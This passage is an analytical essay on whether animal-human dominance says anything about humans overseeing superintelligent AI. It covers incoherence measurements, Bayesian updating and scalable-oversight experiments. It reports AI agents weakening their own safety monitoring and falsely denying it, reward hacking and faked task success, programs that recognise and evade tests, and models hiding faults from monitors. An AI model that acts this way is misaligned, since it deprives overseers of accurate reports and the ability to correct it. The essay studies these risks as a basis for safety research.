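Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot experiment and lists most of its weaknesses himself. The raters were few and had similar backgrounds. They largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question differently. A comment on the later LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* says that the question mixes at least two ideas of coherence. Raters may also have mistaken complexity for confusion. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that a crow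 might be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because people understand fewer of its actions.

He also admits that a less coherent agent can be more effective. He estimates an agent's effective capability by multiplying its total capability by the fraction it applies coherently. If total capability triples while the fraction falls from 80% to 40%, effective capability still rises by half.

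A critic in a LessWrong discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* calls the argument "obviously wrong" because it seems to assume that only a more coherent planner can harm an agent. Sohl-Dickstein's claim is narrower. He doubts only that AI will single-mindedly pursue one wrong goal, and he expects incoherent AI to cause accidents. But the critic has a point, and animals are useful evidence for it. If the raters were right, humans are less coherent than many simpler creatures, yet humans took over those creatures' habitats. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* suggests asking how much influence a system has on its surroundings instead of how coherent it is.

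### Measuring incoherence in language models

Opinions about crows and corporations can show only so much. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper that Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, measured incoherence directly in language models. They gave models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has only bias. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0 for perfectly consistent mistakes to 1 for mistakes with no consistent direction.

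The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Harder questions take longer, which might have explained the result, so the researchers also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but considerably more incoherent.

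Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions but as incoherent or more so on the hardest questions, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

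Averaging E answers reduces variance to about 1/E of its original value but leaves bias unchanged. An agent that has already deleted a file or sent a payment, however, usually cannot go back and average that action with others.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The measure supports a weaker conclusion, because it is a ratio. Here are two invented models:

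| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Stronger model | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 75% |

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that, under the paper's definition, a stronger model can be three times as incoherent as a weaker one even though it behaves less erratically and makes a tenth of the error. A rock would count as extremely coherent. The article also says the paper more or less assumes that AI will not deliberately deceive people.

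The results also depend on the choice of tasks. Most tasks had known right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the training objectives behind them were not seriously wrong. They expect that if developers train a model towards a badly chosen objective, the resulting bias will dominate as the model becomes more capable. Their results are therefore some evidence against the risk that AI will accidentally develop strange goals of its own, but not against the risk that it will competently pursue a goal its developers specified badly.

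### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (Fortune, October 2026). Four days later, the company described two more that bear directly on instrumental convergence. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reported that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the cause might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents were too determined to finish their tasks, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

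These AI agents interfered with the means of overseeing them, even though they had never had to survive or reproduce and people had given them their tasks. No animal case could have provided this evidence, because an animal's resistance to control can always be attributed to instincts that evolved long before any human tried to control it. The agents' behavior counts against the idea that AI won't interfere with oversight unless someone builds in a drive for power.

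The evidence is weaker against Zador and LeCun's claim about where such drives come from. Language models learn from text written by people, who do have evolved drives, so the models may have picked up some human habits along with the language. The false denial could be an example, since people who get caught often deny what they did.

Two cases also don't show that the agents were reasoning as Omohundro predicted. An agent might weaken monitoring because it worked out that monitoring could lead someone to stop it, because the monitoring was slowing down its task, or because it misread an instruction. Researchers can try to tell these apart by first giving hundreds of copies of the agent the same instructions. If nearly all the copies weaken the monitoring, the behaviour is mostly bias in Hägele and colleagues' sense, and if only a few do, it is mostly variance. Researchers can then change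 one detail at a time, such as whether the monitoring slows the task down or whether it could lead someone to stop the agent, and see which changes affect how often the copies weaken the monitoring.

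## From dominance between species to human oversight of AI

Researchers can run an AI agent a hundred times, change one detail and run it again. No gorilla has ever tested a human this way. Some animals fight back against people, and a few drive them off, but none has ever tried to understand what humans were planning, judge the plan and correct it. The species comparison therefore includes many cases of dominance but none in which an animal tried to oversee humans and failed.

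Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, wrote a 1993 essay on the singularity, his name for the time when machines more intelligent than people make the future very hard to foresee. He argued that a superhuman machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. But rabbits have never trained a human, given one a task or checked the results, so their history isn't evidence of how well those methods work.

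A defender of the analogy can reply that the missing cases are themselves evidence. Chimpanzees never tried to oversee humans because they couldn't conceive of it, and perhaps a wide enough gap in intelligence always has this effect. That may be right about chimpanzees, but people already oversee AI every day. If they fail to oversee a superintelligence, it will be for some other reason, and the chimpanzee case doesn't show what that reason would be.

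### Design

Carlsmith's main objection to the species comparison is that people, unlike chimpanzees, can shape how the more capable party is made. Developers choose what a system learns from, how large it is, which behaviour to reward in training, and whether to release it.

He doubts that this influence will be enough. Developers can't write down everything they want, so they usually reward a proxy, something that tends to go along with what they want. In one experiment, researchers wanted an AI to complete a boat race and rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the course. It learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks over and over. In another, people rated an AI's attempts to grasp an object, and it learned to move its hand so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

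Faults like these are easy to fix once someone notices them, but people may not notice them in harder tasks. Suppose an AI that honestly attempts a task succeeds with probability a, and the person rating it overlooks a convincing fake with probability m. If the rater rewards real successes and undetected fakes equally, training favours faking whenever m > a. For a task the rater understands well, a might be 0.95 and m 0.05, so honest work is rewarded far more often. For a task at the edge of the rater's understanding, a might be 0.6 and m 0.7, and the same training would teach the AI to fake.

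Unlike chimpanzees, who had no control over how humans developed, people control how an AI is trained. How much this helps depends on how well they can judge what the AI does. A superintelligence would presumably understand what its developers wanted, but Carlsmith notes that the main difficulty is getting it to pursue what they wanted.

### Inspection and testing

People can inspect an AI system in a way that no animal or employer can inspect a human. They can read every number in a neural network, copy or alter the network, and give it the same task a thousand times with no memory of earlier attempts. In 2022, for example, Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues edited a single fact in a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

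People can read a neural network's numbers without understanding them. Carlsmith contrasts AI with bridges and planes, which engineers design part by part from physical principles they know. Developers of neural networks choose the overall structure and the training process, then experiment to find out what the system can do. He wrote this in 2021, and researchers have learned to interpret more since, but they still have no reliable way to read a large model's aims from its numbers. He also suspects that even if people understood the mechanism well, they might not be able to predict an agent much more sophisticated than they are.

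Testing doesn't require that understanding. If a system passes n independent tests in a row, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 tests, that limit is about 0.3%. A system used a million times a day could still fail up to 3,000 times a day at that rate, so ruling out rare but disastrous behaviour takes a very large number of tests. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves in use as it did in the tests.

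This assumption has failed even for software with little or no intelligence. Carlsmith repeats a story about the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who studied evolution using small programs that copied themselves. To stop them from copying too fast, his system measured each mutant's speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognise the test environment and stop copying there. When Ofria randomised the tests to make them harder to recognise, the programs evolved to do the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so some of them still passed.

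Ofria was far more capable than his programs, yet they still got past his test. He found out and could keep changing the test because its failures did no serious harm. People might not get as many attempts with a superintelligence. It could also deliberately make itself look safer than it is, which Ofria's programs did through mutation and selection and which a plane cannot do. Testing gives people an advantage that gorillas never had, but it becomes less informative as AI gets better at recognising tests.

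### A shared language

When someone suggests that advanced AI might trade with people instead of harming them, a common retort is that humans don't trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade with Ants*, Katja Grace (2023) of AI Impacts agrees that they don't, but argues that ants could do useful things for humans, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing away other insects, looking for leaks inside walls, or just leaving the kitchen when asked. Humans can't get much of this by force. She concludes that the lack of trade has a different explanation from the usual ones, which are that ants have nothing to offer or that humans could simply take it.

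Grace estimates a wage for the ants. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, which would cost around $3 if they accepted sugar, so she guesses that $5 would attract them. She supposes that a colony of meat ants can strip the carcass of a 1.5 kg bandicoot in three weeks, or about 70 grams a day. The crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria probably weigh less than that, so the colony could clean the floor for about $5 a day. Light cleaning by a person in the United States costs around $35 an hour. People can't make this deal because they can't tell the ants what they want done or that they would pay for it, and even if they could, an ant might not remember the agreement five minutes later.

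AI systems can talk to people, so this obstacle doesn't apply to them. Grace argues that useful bargains would be possible even if a superintelligence thought in concepts no human could follow, since a message as simple as "go over there and we won't kill you" would help ants a great deal. She concedes that people may be worse off than ants in another respect, because ants can do things that humans can't, while AI may eventually be able to do everything people can.

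Her argument is about trade, which does not require oversight. A shopkeeper can trade with customers without knowing their plans or being able to correct them. But language also helps with oversight, because people can give an AI detailed instructions, ask why it did something, and compare its answer with what it did.

Language also lets an AI influence its overseers. A zookeeper can't use language to persuade a gorilla, but an AI might persuade an engineer to grant it more access, and one of OpenAI's agents has already falsely denied weakening the company's monitoring. Carlsmith cites a 2017 experiment in which some programs trained to negotiate learned to deceive without being taught to. They feigned interest in an item they didn't value so that they could later concede it. A shared language probably helps overseers on balance, as long as they have other ways to check what the AI tells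 them.

### Understanding minds in general

According to Singularity Weblog's *What Is the Singularity?*, Vinge has compared people's understanding of the world after the singularity to a goldfish's understanding of modern civilisation. He was more cautious in a 1990s email discussion, where he said that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past (quoted in Hanson, 1998, *Singularity*).

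Vinding quotes a good reply to the goldfish comparison from the economist Robin Hanson. Goldfish don't understand humans because they seem incapable of understanding anything abstract. Humans can understand abstractions, and they also have sciences of mind, such as computer science, neuroscience and the study of animal behaviour. Hanson thinks this is enough for people to understand much about a wide variety of possible minds, including many far more capable than humans in many respects.

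Vinding also quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who applies the same idea to an extreme case, the Matrioshka brain, an imaginary computer that surrounds a star and uses its energy. Naam makes statements about it of a kind that a chimpanzee can't make about a human city. He says he could calculate how much computing it could do in the star's lifetime, and could show from the speed of light that messages between several such brains would be slow. He would also expect different patterns of information inside it to compete, since even its resources would be finite.

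Naam's statements are probably true, but they would be little help to someone who had to approve the Matrioshka brain's next decision. A chess fan can predict that Magnus Carlsen will try to win and won't give away his queen for nothing. A fan who could also predict each of his moves would play as well as he does. General knowledge, such as the fact that a computer stops without electricity, is sometimes enough for oversight, but more often the overseer has to judge a particular plan.

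Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet, which MIRI published, gives an example of how that can go wrong. If someone in 1517 saw the design of a modern air conditioner, they wouldn't recognise it as a good way to cool a house, because they didn't know how pressure affects temperature. Yet people in 1517 had language and abstract thought, and some were good mathematicians. Hanson's reply shows that people are not like goldfish, but they may still be like someone from 1517. That would be a much better position than a goldfish's, since the person from 1517 could feel the cold air once the machine was running and could eventually learn how it worked.

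### Checking an answer and finding one

People can often check a solution they would never have found, because finding it may mean trying a huge number of candidates, while checking it means examining only one.

In 1874 the economist William Stanley Jevons asked his readers which two numbers give 8,616,460,799 when multiplied together. He thought it unlikely that anyone but himself would ever know. The obvious method is to divide by one prime number after another, which takes more than 8,000 divisions. But anyone who hears that the numbers are 89,681 and 96,079 can check the answer on paper in a few minutes:

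89,681 × 96,079 = 8,616,460,799

The checker doesn't have to trust whoever found the numbers or know how they did it. With these methods, the checker's advantage also grows quickly with the size of the problem. Doubling the number of digits roughly squares the number of divisions but only quadruples the work of multiplying.

Other problems take about as much work to check as to solve. If a strong chess player says a move is the best available, for example, a weaker player can't confirm it without considering the other moves and the replies to them. A superintelligence would be easier to oversee if more of its work resembled Jevons's puzzle than chess.

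Mathematical proofs can be easy to check even when they are far too long for anyone to read. The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with the company's AI, Claude.

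The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading it at one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take about 16 years. Yet Lean's community certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026).

The program at the core of Lean is far less capable than Claude. It only tests whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. People still have to make sure that the theorem proved is the Riemann hypothesis, but they can do that by reading the statement and its definitions, without reading the proof. A simple program and some careful readers could therefore verify a proof that would take one person 16 years to read. No animal has ever checked a human's work like this, so chimpanzees' failure to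 understand mathematics is no reason to doubt that people can check proofs they couldn't have found.

### What a proof leaves out

Lean could check this proof because the Riemann hypothesis has an exact statement. Most decisions people would want to oversee have no formal specification. Suppose an AI recommends that a city close one of its two hospitals and spend the savings on home visits. Nobody can state in Lean what would make this the right decision. The city would have to decide how to weigh longer ambulance rides against better care at home, and no proof can establish how many nurses would resign.

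Even a formal specification can omit something important. A programmer who wants software to sort a list might specify only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and someone could prove in Lean that it does. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. That omission is easy to spot, but a similar one in the specification for a power grid might not be. An AI that was very good at finding solutions would also be good at finding the ones its overseers forgot to rule out. The ants in Conitzer's memoirs have this problem in an extreme form, since they could never have thought to ask for medicine.

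Checking a proof also shows nothing about the aims of the system that produced it. The same 17 million lines would have passed if they had come from a system that aimed to harm people. Anyone who needs only the theorem can therefore use it without trusting its author. But a company that lets an AI run its computers needs to know what the AI will do, and it could learn very little about that from a thousand correct proofs.

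Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check answers that can't be proved formally. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, who is a human or a weaker AI. A judge who can't find the flaw in a clever argument may still recognise it when the other debater points it out.

### Measurements across a gap

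Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. Early results were encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people worked on difficult tasks with the help of an unreliable chatbot. They did substantially better than they did alone, and better than the chatbot alone, so they weren't simply copying its answers.

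In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested how the size of the gap matters by setting language models of different strengths against one another in four games. One side tried to defeat oversight, for instance by hiding a fault in a program, and the other tried to prevent this. They estimated each model's general ability using Elo ratings, like those in chess, from a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer.

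Success generally fell as the gap grew. Engels and colleagues also estimated success rates for a trusted model overseeing a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, and so on. With the best number of steps and a total gap of 400 points, the estimated rates were between 9.4% and 13.5% in three of the games and 51.7% in debate. The debate figure is barely above the 50% that a judge would get by guessing. A 400-point gap is not enormous, since a chess player that far behind can still expect to score about one point in eleven games.

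In these experiments, a weaker party actually tried to oversee a stronger one, which is a big advantage over the species comparison. But the games were simple, the models played roles the researchers gave them, and the overseers were weaker AI systems instead of people.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to judge claims about little-known developments in science and technology. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. After they read a debate between two copies of a stronger model, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. They did not improve when a single AI argued for one answer. Weaker AI judges showed no comparable gain from debate in most settings, and some became less accurate.

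An accuracy of 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, so one such judge is too unreliable for an important decision. Groups did somewhat better, and a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Engels and colleagues tested a range of capability gaps but no human overseers. Carro and colleagues did test people, but with only one pair of debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) notes that AI-written critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critiques sometimes include invented problems. These results suggest that AI help can make people better overseers, but there is no sign yet that it cancels the effect of a growing capability gap.

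### Chimpanzee-sized and ant-sized gaps

Nobody knows how many Elo points separate a human from a chimpanzee, or whether the question makes sense, but the gap is surely much wider than any in these experiments. It is also very different from the gap between a human and an ant. A chimpanzee can recognise its keepers and learn what each is likely to do next, whereas an ant may not know that people exist. Someone who warns that AI will be to humans as humans are to ants is therefore predicting a more complete loss of oversight than someone who uses chimpanzees in the analogy.

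In *Singularity*, part of the same email discussion as Vinge's remark, the computer scientist Hal Finney (1998) pointed out that insects predict the parts of human behaviour that matter to them. Butterflies avoid large animals, which makes sense because people sometimes try to catch them, and lice, fleas and cockroaches have long thrived alongside humans. Finney concluded that people might be able to predict some simple aspects of a superintelligence's behaviour without coming close to understanding its thoughts.

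A butterfly can escape a net but can't stop people from building on its meadow. The analogy therefore offers some reassurance that humans could survive a superintelligence, but very little that they could oversee one.

The effect of a wide gap also depends on the task. Engels and colleagues first tried their method on a game in which two players take turns adding 1, 2, 3 or 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The player who goes first can always win by starting with 1 and then adding 5 − k whenever the opponent adds k, which brings the total to 6, 11, 16 and 21. A child who knows this rule and goes first will beat a superintelligence, whether the gap between them is like that between a chimpanzee and a human or between an ant and a human.

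Engels and colleagues call this task saturation: beyond a certain level, more intelligence no longer helps. People would be much safer if oversight depended only on such tasks. Checking a Lean proof comes close, because a more intelligent prover can't make an invalid step valid, although it might find a bug in the checker. In persuasion and computer security, more intelligence may keep helping up to a far higher level, so a wider gap between an AI and its overseers could keep weakening oversight.

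### Whether anything lies beyond human understanding

If a superintelligence were only faster than people and had a better memory, they might still understand its reasoning given enough time. If it had thoughts that no human could ever have, they would be more like the ants. The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that there are no such thoughts. His argument goes roughly like this:

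1. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, if it has enough time and memory.
2. People can carry out the steps of any such program too, using pen and paper if necessary.
3. Understanding something means having a good explanation of it, and creating or grasping an explanation is also a kind of computation.
4. People can therefore understand anything that any other mind can understand, if they have enough time and memory, and computers can supply more of both.

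On this view, no mind can surpass people in the way that people surpass chimpanzees. Deutsch's conclusion is stronger than Hanson's, which is only that people can understand a lot about other minds.

The philosopher Colin McGinn disagrees. He argued in 1989 that monkeys can grasp some ideas that rats can't, and people can grasp some that monkeys can't, so there may well be ideas that people can't grasp. He thought the explanation of consciousness might be one.

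The physicist David Wolpert also doubts that human understanding is unlimited. In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), he points out that, for their weight, brains use far more energy than almost any other organ except the heart and liver, and that their structure seems designed to limit this energy use. It would be a little surprising if natural selection had nevertheless produced a mind that could understand everything. Deutsch can reply that universality requires few resources, since even a very simple computer is universal if it has enough memory.

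Wolpert also asks whether people are lucky that their minds can express the mathematics and physics of the world, or whether they can't notice the parts they are unable to express. Nobody can settle this by giving an example of an idea that no human could have, because describing the idea would require having it.

The weakest part of Deutsch's argument is the move from carrying out a program to understanding it. The man in Searle's Chinese Room follows every instruction and, according to Searle, still understands no Chinese. Deutsch doesn't think following the steps is enough, and says that people could also find an explanation of what the program is doing. He may be right, but this doesn't follow from computers being universal. An explanation could be too long and tangled for any person to hold in mind, even if they could check each piece.

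Even if Deutsch is right, overseers would have a problem because their time is limited. If someone needs 16 years of study to understand a plan, they can't usefully approve or reject it in an afternoon. Overseers could use other computers to examine the plan, but then they would need a way to check those computers. They can check proofs with Lean, but for most other decisions they still have to rely on methods like debate, which only slightly outperformed guessing when individual people acted as judges.

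## How far the comparison should move a belief

If a gorilla had plenty of other reasons for being unable to correct a human, its failure is poor evidence that the capability gap was to blame. A short calculation shows how much depends on this. It uses three statements:

- L: a large capability gap by itself defeats oversight by the weaker party.
- E: no other animal has ever overseen humans, who are far more capable than any of them.
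- H: people fail to oversee superintelligence, supposing that somebody builds it.

L has to be limited to overseeing systems that act in the world. If it covered every task, it would already be false, because people can check a proof in Lean that they could never have found.

### The calculation

The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. Suppose someone gives L a probability of 0.3 before considering any animals. If L is true, animals were bound to fail, so P(E|L) = 1. People would very probably fail with superintelligence too, so P(H|L) = 0.95. If L is false, people might still fail for other reasons, such as haste or careless training, so P(H|not L) = 0.4. The starting probability of H is then

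P(H) = 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.565

The remaining input is P(E|not L), the chance that animals would have failed to oversee humans even if a large gap did not guarantee it. Suppose this was likely, at 0.8:

P(E) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86

P(L|E) = 0.3/0.86 = 0.349

P(H|E) = 0.349 × 0.95 + 0.651 × 0.4 = 0.59

Now suppose it would have been surprising, at 0.2:

P(E) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44

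P(L|E) = 0.3/0.44 = 0.682

P(H|E) = 0.682 × 0.95 + 0.318 × 0.4 = 0.78

The same animals therefore raise the probability of H by about three percentage points in one case and 21 in the other.

The structure comes from the model that Dardashti and colleagues built for black holes, with L in the place of the assumption that fluids and black holes share. Their result for the largest possible gain also carries over. Even if the animals made L certain, H could rise by no more than

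(1 − P(L)) × (P(H|L) − P(H|not L)) = 0.7 × 0.55 = 0.385

The comparison should therefore do little to change the belief of someone who already worries about oversight for other reasons. If P(H|not L) were 0.8 instead of 0.4, P(H) would start at about 0.85, and even a surprising record would raise it only to 0.90.

The calculation also assumes that one rule covers both animals and AI. Crowther and colleagues would object to this, as they objected to the same assumption about fluids and black holes. Suppose instead that L is a rule about animals that has only an even chance of extending to AI. P(H|L) then drops to 0.675, halfway between 0.95 and 0.4, and the evidence from animals raises P(H) by half as much, from 0.48 to 0.50 or 0.59.

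### Other reasons the animals failed

Setting P(E|not L) means asking what else could explain the animals' failure. The answer depends on disputes about scale, culture, goals and oversight:

| | The failure was likely anyway if | The failure would have been surprising if |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | gorillas lack particular abilities that people have, such as language | gorillas just have less of one general ability, and AI will have more of it |
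| Culture | humans got ahead through knowledge built up over generations | humans got ahead because each brain was better |
| Goals | humans ignore what gorillas want because of wants that evolved | any very capable agent would resist correction |
| Oversight | gorillas never made, trained or tested a human | gorillas would have failed even with those advantages |

Vinding's view of culture belongs firmly in the left-hand column, since he thinks the human lead over chimpanzees came from steps that nobody can repeat. The last row probably matters most. Almost any theory of intelligence predicts that an animal would fail to oversee humans if it could not talk to them, had no part in making them and never tried to check their plans. This suggests a figure above 0.8. At 0.95, P(H) rises only from 0.565 to 0.571.

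A defender of the comparison can say that these are not separate explanations. Perhaps having no language and never attempting oversight are simply part of being the weaker party across a large capability gap, in which case the gap explains everything and P(E|not L) should be low. But this reply changes L into a rule about gaps so wide that the weaker party cannot talk or think of checking anything. The animal record is better evidence for that rule, but the rule may not apply to people, who could do both when facing a superintelligence.

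Answers about goals have a larger effect on P(H|not L). If very capable AI tends to resist correction, people could lose control of it even if L is false, which raises that probability. This worry rests on arguments about planning and training that don't depend on the comparison with gorillas.

### Old evidence

Almost everyone who hears the gorilla comparison already knows the facts about gorillas. If someone's probability for E is already 1, then P(H|E) equals P(H), and hearing the argument should not change their probability for H. The 0.565 in the calculation is the probability for a hypothetical person who knows nothing about animals. A real person should already be at 0.59, 0.78, or some other value, depending on their view of the animals.

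Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence, and it arises in physics too. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory could explain. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounted for the difference. Physicists took this as strong support for the new theory, though they had known about the discrepancy for more than fifty years.

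Daniel Garber proposed in 1983 that scientists in such cases learn a logical fact, namely that the theory implies the old observation. Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson, and separately Jan Sprenger, later extended the idea to theories that explain an observation without strictly implying it. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that these later versions are either unsound or under-motivated.

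Even if Garber is right, his solution helps the gorilla argument only a little. Einstein needed a difficult calculation to connect his theory to Mercury's orbit, whereas anyone can see at once that L would explain why gorillas do not supervise humans. Someone who had never noticed that connection might reasonably change their mind once, but hearing about gorillas again should not move them further.

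Someone who keeps updating on the same comparison can lose money. Suppose a woman gives H a probability of 0.59 but raises it to 0.62 when she hears the comparison again, which is what the calculation gives if she counts the same record twice. She sells a ticket for £59 that pays £100 if H is true. The next day she hears the comparison again at a talk about gorillas and buys the ticket back for £62. She has lost £3 whether or not H is true, and she could have predicted the loss. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen used an argument of this kind against any rule for raising probabilities without new evidence.

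Analogies can still help to set a starting probability, but they may then be counted twice. If the person in the example chose 0.3 for L because they had gorillas in mind, the 0.3 already reflects that comparison, and the step to 0.59 counts it again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes letting people revise their starting probabilities without following any rule, as archaeologists in effect do when they find a new use for old data. This avoids van Fraassen's objection but gives no guidance on how large the revision should be.

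People seem to treat analogies as a kind of evidence. In *Beyond candidate inferences*, Rogers and Landy gave 300 American adults a made-up story about two rival explanations for a substance in the human brain. In the story, a scientist suggested that rats' brains worked the same way and tested the idea on rats. Participants read that the test had succeeded, that it had failed, or that there were no results yet. Reading that it had succeeded made people about three quarters of a standard deviation more confident in the matching explanation for humans, and also more confident in the analogy itself.

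That was a sensible response, because the rat result was new. Everyone in the experiment heard the analogy, so the experiment doesn't show how much an analogy sways people when no new result comes with it, as is usual with gorilla analogies.

### When direct evidence takes over

A person whose father has Huntington's disease has a 50% chance of having inherited the gene. Once a genetic test comes back, the father's illness no longer affects that estimate, because the test shows directly whether the person has the gene.

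Direct evidence about AI could make the species comparison redundant in the same way. Suppose researchers showed that people can reliably oversee an AI far more capable than they are. L would be false, P(H) would be 0.4, and no fact about gorillas could raise it. If experiments on AI had instead raised someone's probability for L to 0.95, P(H) would already be 0.92, and even a surprising animal record would raise it only to 0.94. Dardashti and colleagues describe this effect for black holes, where independent grounds for the shared assumption remove most of the support that an experiment on a fluid could have given.

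They also prove that, under their assumptions, physicists learn less from a system they understand well than from one they are unsure about. An experiment on superfluid helium-3 would teach them more about black holes than one on a Bose–Einstein condensate, whose physics they know better. By the same reasoning, gorillas are a poor source, because everyone already knew they could not supervise humans. Testing whether a weaker AI will catch a stronger one hiding a fault in a program can change researchers' minds, because they do not know the result in advance.

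The direct evidence so far comes from measurements of weaker models overseeing stronger ones, across gaps much smaller than the one between a gorilla and a human. Those results might not hold across a gap many times wider. Animals are the only evidence about gaps of that size, but they are weak evidence even there, because they lack everything that people would bring to the task of overseeing a stronger system.

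Blake Richards and three colleagues, writing in Noema, accept that some species have driven less intelligent ones to extinction, but they reject the idea that this happens "naturally" whenever one species is more intelligent. They suggest another source of direct evidence, which is whether AI passes checkpoints that lie on any path to human extinction. If AI passed several of them, people would have a much better reason for alarm than anything in the history of primates, and they would have it before extinction happened. But an AI capable of hiding its abilities might pass a checkpoint without anyone noticing.

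### Counting the same animals twice

A speaker who mentions gorillas, then chimpanzees, then ants may seem to have offered three pieces of evidence. If a listener treats them as independent and gives each a P(E|not L) of 0.8, the chance of all three animals failing if L is false is 0.8³, or 0.512. P(H) then rises to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for one animal. With ten animals it reaches 0.84. If the listener sets P(E|not L) at 0.2 instead, three animals are enough to raise P(H) to 0.94.

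The animals here are no more independent of each other than the species that humans dominate. If gorillas failed because they have no language, chimpanzees and ants would fail too. Suppose that once gorillas have failed, each further animal has a 0.99 chance of failing even if L is false. Adding chimpanzees and ants then leaves P(H) at 0.59.

Laboratory versions of black holes vary far more than cases of animals overseeing humans. They include condensates, moving fluids and pulses of light, so each success rules out some explanations that apply only to one material. Even so, with the values Dardashti and colleagues chose, someone already more than half convinced of the shared assumption would have learned nearly everything these experiments could teach them after three or four successes.

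Independent evidence would have to come from a case where the likely excuses do not apply, such as one where the weaker party had language, had made the stronger one, and tried to correct it. People overseeing AI are such a case, but no pair of species is.

### From zero bits to a strong default

One bit of evidence doubles the odds of a hypothesis. In the calculation, the animal record provides about 0.16 bits of evidence for H if the animals were likely to fail anyway, and about 1.4 bits if their failure would have been surprising. The positions people actually hold range from below these values to well above them.

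A commenter on LessWrong puts the value of the comparison at about zero bits. The commenter argues that orangutans did not invent humans, and that human evolution differs from how companies train AI in so many ways that whatever happens with AI will have very different causes. This amounts to setting P(E|not L) close to 1, or to denying that any one rule covers both cases. If P(E|not L) is 0.95, the record is worth 0.04 bits, which is about zero, and many readers could reach the same view from the table above.

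Giving the comparison no weight isn't an optimistic view. Someone who does so stays at 0.565, and could hold a much higher figure because of their beliefs about training or goals.

Carlsmith gives no number for the comparison, but he calls it "suggestive, but far from airtight," which probably belongs near the 0.8 calculation. He cautions in a note that the most powerful human actors have been groups such as countries and companies, not individuals, and that human success may owe as much to technology, culture and trade as to intelligence. Both points are further explanations of the human lead, so both raise P(E|not L). His remaining worry is mostly about what humans have done to the Earth, including Tokyo and the Bingham Canyon Mine. These examples are evidence that intelligent agents can transform their surroundings, which is a different claim from L. His probability estimates are for existential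 catastrophe, so they cannot be compared with the values of H here.

Hinton gives more weight to the lack of examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. In *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*, Bowkis (2025) replies that people already exert control over nation states, whose combined skills and knowledge far exceed any individual's. Bowkis regards states and large corporations as the best available analogues of highly capable AI.

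If states count, they are evidence against L, and the comparison can lower the probabilities of L and H instead of raising them. Suppose people's control over states is half as likely if L is true as it is if L is false. Combined with an animal record that was likely even if L is false, this lowers the probability of L from 0.3 to 0.21 and that of H from 0.565 to 0.52.

States are probably weak evidence that people could control a superintelligence. Every decision a state makes passes through people, who can explain it, leak it or refuse to carry it out. Carlsmith similarly argues that human abilities constrain companies, and human values guide them, in ways that would not apply to a company made up entirely of AI systems. States show that people can control something more capable than any one of them when it is made of people, which a superintelligence would not be.

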